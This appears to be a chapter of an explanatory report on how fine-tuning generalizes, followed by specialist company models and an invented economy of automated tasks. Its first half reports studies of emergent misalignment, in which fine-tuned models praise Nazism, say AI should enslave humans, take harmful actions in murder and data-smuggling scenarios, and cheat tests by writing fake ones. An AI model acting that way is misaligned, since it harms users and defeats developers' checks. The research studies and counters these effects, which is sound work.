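Teaching a model a behavior can damage unrelated skills. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers in which Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, applied a philosophy of impermanence to many kinds of question. The philosophy was meant to discourage self-interested misconduct, and in simulated scenarios about murder and smuggling out data, the rate of harmful actions fell from at least 40% to about 2%. But accuracy on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, also fell, from 70% to about 48%.

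Part of this loss came from answers that never reached a conclusion. In a run that trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the model gave a readable final answer to about 71% of the questions, down from 98% before training. It was also less accurate on the questions it did finish.

Mixing in 2,956 of Qwen3-32B's own answers to ordinary requests brought the GPQA score back to 68.7% and kept harmful actions at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet's answers to the same requests didn't help, with GPQA accuracy at only 38.9% in a single run. So the benefit depended more on who wrote the extra answers than on the variety they added. This supports the suspicion that human-written mathematics solutions harmed Ren and colleagues' model partly because they were unlike its own writing.

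The order of training also mattered. When the model was trained on its own answers after the philosophy training instead of alongside it, the science score recovered, but harmful actions returned to roughly their original rate.

This evidence comes mostly from one science test, GPQA. In the smaller model that learned concern for animals, the source of the training answers affected GPQA scores but made no clear difference to scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

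### Insecure code and harmful advice

The best-known case of unwanted spread comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026). In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of held-out requests, as expected. It also answered harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology and giving dangerous advice.

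Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight selected questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning and gave them 20% of the time afterward. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

Three controls narrow down the cause. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests produced similar behavior. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security, and misalignment didn't spread. Since the code was the same, the difference must come from what the request implied about the answer. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the code matters, since giving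 someone a flaw is malicious when it is hidden but not when they asked for it.

The loss of OpenAI's safety training during fine-tuning can't fully explain the misalignment, because a base model without such training also became misaligned. (The base model answered every question with code, so Betley and colleagues had to put the questions inside a web program, where it is hard to tell a malicious answer from ordinary insecure code.) But some loss of safety training may contribute. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more.

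The size of the effect also depends on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and further risky advice no longer brought it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

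### Why the broad lesson can be easier to learn

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. In the medical data, "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine" fit every example. A model with two weights shows one reason why training may move towards the first rule. Let the log-odds of a harmful answer be

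$$z = b + wm$$

where $m$ is 1 for a medical question and 0 for an unrelated one. The model starts with $b=-4$ and $w=0$, so about 2% of its answers to any question are harmful. Because $m=1$ in every training example, each step changes $b$ and $w$ by the same amount. When $z$ reaches 4 on medical questions, which makes 98% of those answers harmful, $b$ has risen to 0 and $w$ to 4. On an unrelated question, $z$ is now 0 and half of the answers are harmful.

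A perfectly narrow solution would keep $b$ at −4 and raise $w$ to 8. It has the same training loss, but the weights move a distance of 8 instead of about 5.7. Training on medical questions alone does not favor this solution.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared general and narrow solutions in real models in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the general solution was much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Zhang and colleagues also looked for narrower solutions by training a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. No run produced a model that behaved substantially better on other questions at a similar or lower training loss.

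In the two-weight model, a question that is half medical ($m=0.5$) gets a harmful answer 88% of the time, so the spread weakens with distance from the training data. Real models behave similarly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 ordinary prompts lay from the training examples inside the original model. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They grouped the prompts and reported the layer that gave the best correlation, so the answer to any single prompt is harder to predict.)

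How far a narrow lesson spreads depends on the format of the training data as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as a programming exercise with the same content, training on it caused much less misalignment on ordinary questions. Betley and colleagues found that their models trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the questions asked for a reply in the form of code.

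Researchers disagree about why the lesson spreads to other subjects. One theory is that the model already has internal features that represent a malicious kind of author, and fine-tuning strengthens them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides strong evidence for this. Removing a small set of these features from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of cases.

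But Li and colleagues found no single direction inside the network that explained every case. The direction they extracted after training on medical advice was very similar to the one from financial advice but almost unrelated to the one from insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. When they instructed a model to be evil, its harmful answers did not show the usual dependence on distance. So "the model has become evil" is a poor description of what fine-tuning does, even if features linked to malicious authors help to spread the effect.

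### The role that the prompt sets

Developers often put a fixed instruction, called a system prompt, before every training example. It may give the model a role, or persona, such as a playful mentor. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how this role affects the spread of a habit. They taught two models four habits, including mentioning goblins and cheating on programming tests, under 15 system prompts each. That made 120 fine-tuned models, which they tested under other prompts too. They defined narrowness as

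$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \overline{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how strongly the habit appears under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is the average under the other prompts.

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody gives it a role, and that this persona influences its behavior in every other role. Under this explanation, training with a prompt close to the default changes something that all roles share, so the habit spreads, while training with a more unusual prompt has a more local effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before fine-tuning. Prompts that moved it farther tended to produce narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B.

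A further experiment supports a causal link. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to respond to ordinary web text the same way under the "playful mentor" prompt as it does by default. They then taught it to cheat under this prompt, and the cheating spread completely. Its narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the first step.

Developers can also confine a habit deliberately. The ordinary SFT loss places no constraint on what the model does under other prompts. Zhao and colleagues added one:

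$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y \mid s_{\text{train}}, x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\big)\right]$$

The first term trains the model $\pi$ to show the habit under the training prompt $s_{\text{train}}$. The second penalizes $\pi$ for differing from the original model $\pi_0$ when there is no special prompt. A simpler version mixes the original model's default answers into the training data. Each table cell gives the percentage of answers that showed the habit under the training prompt ("You are a helpful assistant"), followed by the average percentage under other prompts.

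| Training | Goblins, Qwen | Goblins, Llama | Cheating, Qwen | Cheating, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 56.0 / 39.4 | 60.1 / 50.5 | 69.0 / 69.5 | 87.9 / 87.1 |
| With the penalty | 61.0 / 4.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 | 74.2 / 10.7 | 86.7 / 24.5 |
| With the original model's answers | 62.7 / 4.0 | 64.7 / 5.4 | 85.1 / 9.2 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

Both methods mostly confined the habit to its training prompt, although they constrained the model only under the default prompt. In the two-weight model, they correspond to adding examples with $m=0$, which stop $b$ from rising.

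A similar penalty worked in RL, where the model could earn full reward by writing a fake test that its program always passed. After ordinary RL, the model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept most of its improvement at programming. The penalty nearly eliminated cheating even under the training prompt, probably because in RL the model has to produce the trick before training can reinforce it.

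### Habits and skills

These experiments show that even closely supervised training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior on other subjects. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and its answers to questions about ruling the world changed. The examples determine how the model responds to similar inputs, but its responses to other inputs depend on what it associated with such examples in pretraining, and on the format and the prompt. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails therefore can't assume that the model will behave as before on other tasks.

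But habits spread to other subjects more easily than skills do. Qwen3-4B could already box an answer, and GPT-4o had already read plenty of malicious text. Fine-tuning only made them produce boxes and malicious text more often. The smallest of Ren and colleagues' mathematics models learned to announce checks without learning how to check. Larger models that knew enough to benefit from the habit became better programmers.

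Measurements of misalignment also need to distinguish new behavior from lost ability. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) count a change as emergent misalignment only if it reflects new behavior, so their benchmark tests ability separately. Both effects appeared in Qwen3-32B, whose philosophy training carried over to scenarios about murder and stolen data, while its accuracy in science fell by more than 20 points.

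## Company models compared with general ones: Bridgewater, Thomson Reuters and BloombergGPT

A company that trains a model for one job may not mind if the model gets worse at everything else, but it needs the model to do that job better or more cheaply than a general model it could rent. In 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater and the information company Thomson Reuters both reported that their models met this standard. General models had already outperformed two specialized models, BloombergGPT and OpenAI's o1-ioi, at the work their developers built them for.

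### Sorting an investor's reading

Bridgewater's investors receive more news, research and email than they can read. In June 2026, the firm's AIA Labs described an attempt to automate the sorting, using a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* covers six tasks:

- Is a news article relevant to a senior investment professional?
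- Does a central bank document signal where interest rates are heading?
- Does a research document help to answer an investor's question?
- Does a research document contain one-off analysis as well as its usual boilerplate, and on which page does that analysis end?
- Where does the boilerplate in a document begin?
- Where does the boilerplate in an email begin?

Investors find these tasks trivial but struggle to explain how they do them. In one example, a story about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland was irrelevant, while a story about US stocks falling after Trump threatened new tariffs on China was relevant.

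Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. Better instructions from Bridgewater's experts raised this to the mid-70s. For example, it helped to ask for three labels for news articles instead of two: relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant. Automatic methods for improving the prompt did not raise accuracy any more. The best frontier model reached 78.2%, just short of the 80% that investors expected from a system they could trust.

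Bridgewater then tried training its own model. It first bought labels from people without financial expertise, but many were wrong and the resulting models did badly. To save the experts' time, the team trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the experts only the cases where the model and the label disagreed. This should catch occasional mistakes but could miss ones the labelers made consistently, because the model would learn to make them too.

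### Three changes to the training

The team started from Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The published recipe combines RL with distillation, which trains one model to match another's probabilities. It has no SFT stage.

The first version used GRPO, a common form of RL, which raised accuracy from 44.8% to 73.5%. Three changes then brought it to 84.7%.

The first change was to the order of the examples. Each batch contained examples of only one task instead of all six, and the batches rotated through the tasks.

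The second change, a loss called CISPO, deals with the delay between generating an answer and training on it. The model's weights have usually changed a little by then, so the algorithm gives each token more or less influence depending on how much its probability has changed. CISPO caps that influence so that a few tokens can't dominate the update. The team used different limits for increases and decreases.

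The third change was a drift penalty like the one in InstructGPT's training, but measured from a "teacher", an earlier copy of the same model. Every 20 steps, the current model became the new teacher, but only if its accuracy on separate validation documents had reached a new high. As with Anchored Learning, described earlier, the moving reference point restrains change in each stage of training but doesn't limit the total.

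To measure what each part contributed, the team removed one at a time from the full recipe.

| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.8 |
| GRPO only | 73.5 |
| Full recipe | 84.7 |
| Full recipe with all tasks mixed in each batch | 72.2 |
| Full recipe without CISPO | 74.6 |
| Full recipe without the teacher | 72.4 |
| Full recipe with a teacher that never changes | 81.6 |

The individual gains can't be added together. Removing the teacher lowers the score by 12.3 points, which is more than the 11.2 points that all three changes together added to GRPO. The changes seem to work only in combination, although some of these differences may be due to chance.

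### What the 84.7% leaves open

Bridgewater's model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best frontier model and cost 13.8 times less to run per task. But Bridgewater designed the test, and its investors decided which answers were right. The score therefore measures how often the model agreed with them, not whether reading the selected documents led to better investments.

Both companies also benefit from a good result. Thinking Machines sells access to Tinker, the service Bridgewater used. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company is betting that businesses want customizable models more than the smartest general model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* also notes both companies' interests and says the comparison is not truly independent.

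The Bridgewater team also concluded that newer frontier models were barely improving at these tasks. It gave the example of GPT-5.4, which cost 43% more than GPT-5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. Two releases from one developer are weak evidence of a trend, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2.

The published results don't cover robustness, transfer or retention. The test documents were new to the model, but they came from the six tasks it was trained on. The team could have measured robustness by testing on documents from later months or on emails with an unfamiliar layout, and transfer by training on five tasks and testing on the sixth.

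If fine-tuning weakened a model's other abilities, that would matter more for Bridgewater's larger goal than for sorting documents. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the firm's own version of the report, says Bridgewater wants an "artificial investor" that matches experts in all of their activities, and describes document sorting as one of the simplest.

### Thomson Reuters and the cost of light fine-tuning

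Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, did measure whether its fine-tuned models kept their general abilities, because its first attempts at fine-tuning had gone wrong. The company began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026), which draws on an interview with the company's chief technology officer, Joel Hron. The models got better at the target tasks and worse at other things.

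In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), a team from Thomson Reuters and its academic partners, trained seven chat models of up to 80 billion weights for law or medicine. They then compared the models with the originals on 28 benchmarks to measure losses in general ability. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused the largest losses, even though half of its 60,000 examples were general. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did less damage and could partly reverse the losses from SFT.

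Some of the losses were easy to miss because they showed up on only some tests. After legal training, one Qwen model scored 0.4% higher than before on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher at following instructions, but 16.4% lower on tests in other languages.

### How Thomson Reuters trained its model

The company then built Thomson, a family of models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe making the largest one from Qwen3.5-397B, an open chat model with 397 billion weights. They changed all the weights instead of using LoRA, and trained in three main stages.

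The first stage changed the model's values, including how it handled politically disputed topics. The researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished its responses to sensitive prompts from those to neutral ones, and partly removed that direction. They then trained the model with DPO on answers revised to fit a public set of principles.

The second stage was continued pretraining, which is further training at predicting text. The researchers selected 200 billion tokens from more than 19 trillion. Roughly a third came from the company's documents, a third from rewritten versions of such documents (many turned into lessons with questions and answers), and a third from general text, mathematics and code, to preserve the model's existing abilities.

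This still damaged the chat model's other skills. The researchers tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training. Each reduced the damage but also reduced how much the model learned about law by a similar amount. After the later training, none of the resulting models was better, in law or in general, than one that had skipped continued pretraining.

Averaging the weights worked better, as it had for the image classifier CLIP. The best results came from training hard on the new text, then averaging the new weights with those from before this stage, giving the new ones only a small share. Averaging did worse than plain SFT in the earlier experiment with invented writers, but there the averaged model was the final one, while here it was trained much further.

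The third stage used DPO and then RL, first on general requests and then on long research tasks with search tools. Chen and colleagues left out a separate SFT stage because they had found that it caused rapid forgetting. They did keep the SFT loss as one part of their DPO objective:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_{\text{better}}) - h(y_{\text{worse}})]\big) + \alpha L_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{better}})$$

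$h(y)$ is the average change in the log-probability of an answer's tokens since DPO began, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term only rewards a wider gap between the two answers, so training could make both less likely, as long as the worse one's probability fell faster. The SFT term prevents this by raising the better answer's probability. The researchers made $\alpha$ large for tasks with strict facts or formats, and small or zero where many answers would be acceptable.

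### Did Thomson keep its general abilities?

The table compares Thomson with the Qwen model it came from and with Claude Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall average of the ten models in the main comparison. All scores are percentages from Thomson Reuters' own tests.

| Test | Qwen3.5 | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (average of ten tests) | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Tax (average of two tests) | 81.9 | 85.1 | 86.3 |
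| Following instructions | 85.6 | 91.4 | 86.1 |
| Long texts | 53.0 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2 | 73.7 | 71.4 |
| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| "Robustness" (one of the safety tests) | 66.7 | 60.3 | 78.2 |
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |

Thomson kept most of Qwen's abilities, a much better result than the company got in its early experience with LoRA. But besides its losses in programming, which Chen and colleagues call the only area of mild forgetting, Thomson lost 2.5 points on factual accuracy and 6.4 on the test labeled robustness.

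Two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long texts, account for more than half of the overall gain of 5.5 points. The average gain on the other 22 is 2.9 points. The score for long texts had already risen from Qwen's original 53.0 to 74.6 after the first stage, which was about values, so the original score may reflect a problem with how Qwen ran on that test.

The gains outside law and tax aren't clear evidence of transfer either. The later training included mathematics, science, safety, instructions and several languages, so it covered many of the general skills the researchers tested.

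In a blind comparison covering more than 3,000 conversations, experts chose Thomson's answers over those of each of five OpenAI and Anthropic models 53% to 62% of the time. But this was a test of complete systems, and Thomson could search the company's legal databases and news while the others searched the web. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) reports that sources supported 83% of Thomson's claims, compared with 65% and 68% of the claims from two frontier models, and the same caveat applies.

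The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing. The whole effort, including staff, legal experts and earlier experiments, cost about $40 million, most of it for research and infrastructure the company can reuse. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance*, an outside summary, notes that the improvement over general models is fairly small and that Thomson Reuters still has to convince customers it is worth the price.

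Lorica reports that Thomson handles about 5% to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, and mainly reviews large collections of documents such as contracts. Claude, GPT, Gemini and smaller models do the rest. Hron told LawNext (*Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM*, 2026) that the model had to lead in law but didn't need to match general models in every respect.

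### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Three years earlier, the financial data company Bloomberg had also tried to combine specialist and general ability. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion weights, trained from scratch on a dataset of about 51% financial text and otherwise general text. It was a specialized base model, not a fine-tuned one, so its results bear more on specialization than on fine-tuning.

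BloombergGPT did much better on financial tasks than earlier general models of broadly similar size, without doing worse on general ones. But OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month Bloomberg announced its model. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with Bloomberg's published scores on five tests, using the same number of examples in the prompt. The last column shows the scores of a smaller model trained for that one task.

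| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts about a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

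(The last row shows accuracy. The others are F1 scores.)

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons with BloombergGPT, leading by more than 30 points on classifying the tone of financial news and on answering questions about financial figures. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's size was one reason. GPT-4 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback and BloombergGPT was not, so the comparison doesn't show that training on financial text was useless.

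The single-task models did better, clearly beating GPT-4 at classifying headlines and finding names. One also scored 56.3 to GPT-4's 46.9 at identifying how two names in a company filing were related. Li and colleagues found that the best method for finding names scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements but only 17.2 after training on a general dataset. A narrow model can therefore beat a much larger one on documents like those it was trained on and do very poorly on others.

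### A programming specialist and its successor

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, but another OpenAI model later overtook it. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained with RL to reason at length, and trained it further with RL on difficult programming problems.

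OpenAI also designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. For each part of a problem, the model wrote 10,000 programs. The system ran them on test inputs the model had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit the human contestants had.

On Codeforces, a programming contest website, o1 had a rating of 1,673. The specialist's extra RL added 134 points, rejecting programs that failed the published sample tests added 285, and the rest of the selection procedure added 122, for a final rating of 2,214. So most of the specialist's advantage came from software around the model rather than from fine-tuning.

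OpenAI's next model, o3, reached 2,724 without a selection procedure designed for programming. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 395.64 points, compared with 213 for o1-ioi under the same limit on submissions. A gold medal required about 360. OpenAI had o3 write only about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing. During training, o3 had learned to check its work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with a faster one's.

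This shows that more general RL could replace o1-ioi's hand-built procedure. OpenAI reported no tests of o1-ioi outside programming, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning had made it narrow. The comparison was also unequal, because o3 had much more RL than o1 and, for the IOI test, more recent data.

Hand-built selection was still useful for weaker models. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used a similar system of grouping and ranking programs with gpt-oss-120b, an open general model. With it, the model reached the gold medal standard on the 2025 IOI problems.

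### Private judgment, changing inputs and the next model

The clearest difference between the successful and unsuccessful specialist models is whether a general model's developer could get the same information. Bridgewater trained on its investors' private judgments. For Thomson Reuters, senior lawyers spent months listing what a good answer to a difficult question must contain. By contrast, a program can check solutions to contest problems, so OpenAI could train o3 without anyone's private judgment.

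Having private text isn't enough for a company's model to beat a general one. Bloomberg had a large private archive, but its own news and analysis made up just 0.7% of BloombergGPT's training data. Web pages made up 42%, and GPT-4 had probably learned from many similar pages. The five tests also called for fairly ordinary judgments, such as whether a news story was positive, which GPT-4 could learn to make without Bloomberg's archive.

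A general model can also receive private knowledge through its prompt. At Bridgewater, written instructions raised frontier models' scores by about 25 points, while the trained model's final lead was 6.5 points. Supplying this knowledge was harder at the software company C3 AI, whose programming system doesn't appear in public training data. Lorica reports that frontier models with access to the documentation passed only 11% of the company's internal tests. Adding agents and tools raised this to about 60%, but each answer then took around two minutes.

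A specialized model's lead also depends on whether its inputs stay the same. Publishers change their layouts, and an irrelevant story about Greenland could become relevant if tariffs followed. *FinGPT* (2023) warns that financial markets change so quickly that a model like BloombergGPT soon goes out of date, and estimates that training it cost $2.67 million. Thomson avoids part of this problem by searching current databases when it answers. But a better general model can outperform a specialized one even when the inputs are stable, as happened to o1-ioi in a contest with fixed rules.

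Lower running costs can justify a specialized model even when it is no more accurate. *How Intercom Cut $250K/Month by Ditching GPT for Qwen* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a customer-service company that spent $250,000 a month on GPT for a single summarizing task, then switched to a fine-tuned model with 14 billion weights. If a company could cut that bill by a factor of 13.8, as Bridgewater did, it would save about $232,000 a month. Those savings would pay for a $450,000 training run in about two months, but would take about 14 years to pay for a $40 million project.

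More recent results suggest that cheap specialized systems can still beat newer general models. *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs*, published by the AI company Noeri in November 2026, covers systems built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model. It reports that one of them fully completed 40.5% of a set of legal tasks at $0.92 each, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 18.5% at $6.40. On business operations, the figures were 50.4% at $0.02 and 35.8% at $0.39. Noeri sells these systems and ran the tests itself. It also improved the data and the software around the model, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from fine-tuning.

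Some savings are possible without fine-tuning. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) adapted the instructions to each model on a banking benchmark and, in one version, passed difficult situations to a larger model. The 7% excludes the developers' time.

Companies can also respond to better general models by retraining their specialist models from a newer open model. C3 AI has done this across five generations, and Thomson Reuters has changed its starting model many times. Developers can reuse their labels and tests each time, but they have to repeat the training and the comparison with general models, which will have improved as well. Forrester, a research firm, lists other companies that released specialist models over the past year, including the insurer Travelers and the legal software company Harvey. It contrasts them with Databricks, which stopped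 work on its own general model because the costs were too high.

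## Whether an economy can be automated one trained task at a time

Bridgewater's document sorter suggests that a specialist model can be worth training for one kind of work at one company. But an economy contains thousands of kinds of work. Fine-tuned models could automate most of them only if companies trained a specialist for nearly every task, or if fine-tuning produced models that could also do work they weren't trained on.

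### Three routes to large economic effects

The most direct way to automate an economy one task at a time is to build a large collection of specialist systems. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described AI as a growing set of services, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. In this arrangement, "general intelligence" describes the whole collection, and no single system needs to have it.

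A sympathetic critic returned to the report more than four years later. The critic had taken it to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the cheapest, so that automation would spread slowly. Pretraining changes this, because many tasks can share one base model. In the critic's example, automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Suppose instead that a base model costs $999 billion and adapting it to a task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but the first hundred together cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Once somebody has paid for the base model, automation could spread very quickly. (The critic adds that base models become general by degrees, so it is debatable how sudden the change would be.)

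The critic argues that even if one base model can learn almost anything, companies will still want specialists because small models cost less to run than large ones. A company will therefore shrink its fine-tuned model as far as the task allows. Translation might allow a lot more shrinking than running a company, which might allow none. On this view, companies make specialists narrow on purpose because giving up other abilities saves money.

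A single model could instead learn new tasks on the job, as a new employee does. Researchers call this continual learning. Nobody would have to foresee each task or prepare a training set for it.

The remaining route is for developers to train a single model on a very wide range of tasks before release, in the hope that few customer requests will be entirely new to it. Today's chat assistants are closest to this.

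Poor generalization would harm each route differently. Specialist models mainly need to be robust. A model that learns on the job also needs retention, or it could forget how to do the filing as it learns to do the accounts. A broadly trained model depends most on transfer, because no developer can train it on every task.

### An invented economy of 1,000 tasks

An invented example shows how much the cost of specialists matters. Suppose an economy has 1,000 tasks, and automating the $r$-th most valuable one is worth $10 million divided by $r$ each year. The top task is then worth $10 million, the second $5 million and the last $10,000, and all of them together are worth about $75 million. A specialist does its task perfectly and costs $c$ a year to train and maintain. Companies will train one for each of the top $n$ tasks, where $n$ is $10 million divided by $c$, rounded down. The share of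 the total value they automate is

$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{1000}}$$

The table starts from a cost of $200,000. It then shows what happens if companies must retrain four times as often because of poor robustness, assuming the whole cost rises in proportion, and what happens if the cost falls tenfold.

| Yearly cost of a specialist | Tasks worth automating | Share of the value | Gain after paying for the specialists |
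|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 50 | 60% | $35 million |
| $800,000 (retraining four times as often) | 12 | 41% | $21 million |
| $20,000 (costs fall tenfold) | 500 | 91% | $58 million |

Poor robustness rules out 38 of the 50 specialists but only about a third of the value they produced, because the most valuable tasks are worth the extra cost. Whether the result counts as transformative depends on the definition. If value is proportional to wages, 60% would meet Karnofsky's threshold of work that earns more than half of the world's wages. It would not meet a definition that requires the vast majority of economically important tasks.

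This result depends on a few tasks being worth far more than the rest. If the same $75 million were spread evenly over the 1,000 tasks, each would be worth about $75,000. No specialist would be worth training at $200,000, but all 1,000 would be at $20,000 each, so automation would not spread gradually as training costs fell.

Some evidence suggests that economic value is spread unevenly across types of work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, counts about 1.7 million US software engineering jobs, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs, with median pay of around $70,000. Multiplying the number of jobs by median pay gives very roughly $226 billion a year for software and $25 billion for writing. In *GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and Patel expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where very capable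 models earn a high return, rather than from the whole economy.

The figure of 1,000 tasks has some basis in data. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* reports an estimate, based on two decades of data from the freelancing website Upwork, that the work posted there breaks down into 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. But clients have already packaged this work so that a stranger can do it, which no one has done for much of the work employees do.

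### Specialists against a rented general model

The invented economy leaves out the option of renting a general model. Suppose a general model costs $g$ for each piece of work, a specialist costs $s$, and the specialist also has a fixed cost of $F$ a year. The specialist is cheaper once the yearly volume exceeds

$$\frac{F}{g-s}$$

If $F$ is $200,000 and the general model costs $1 per document, a specialist 13.8 times cheaper to run, like Bridgewater's, costs about 7 cents per document. The company then needs to process roughly 215,000 documents a year, or nearly 600 a day, before the specialist saves money. Specialists therefore suit high-volume work, while a task that comes up twice a month will go to a general model or stay with a person.

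General models can also be too expensive. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models now available, is already too expensive for many tasks. This supports the argument from running cost. It also means a model can be general enough for a task and still not automate it, because it costs too much to run.

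### Work that joins tasks together

A more serious omission is the work between tasks. Somebody has to notice that a task needs doing, collect what it requires, check the result and pass it on. Suppose the value of each task reflects the time people spend on it, and producing anything requires some of every task. If specialist models remove 60% of the working time, people can produce at most 2.5 times as much as before. If they remove 91%, the limit is about 11 times.

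Suppose that for every four hours the specialists save, people spend one hour joining the pieces. The limit falls from 2.5 to 1.8 in the first case and from 11 to about 3 in the second. The joining work matters more as an economy gets closer to full automation, and making the specialists cheaper does not reduce it.

Epoch AI's explanation of why AI hadn't automated more jobs by February 2026 is partly about how researchers build benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval consists of realistic tasks from many US occupations, which experts helped to write. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval soon after the benchmark came out, yet the effect on the economy remained small. According to Epoch AI, researchers need clean tasks with a clear end so that they can run a test quickly and often, but real work is messier. Brand and Burnham (2026) reach a similar view of GDPval and two other benchmarks in *What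 do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect models with better scores to be more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

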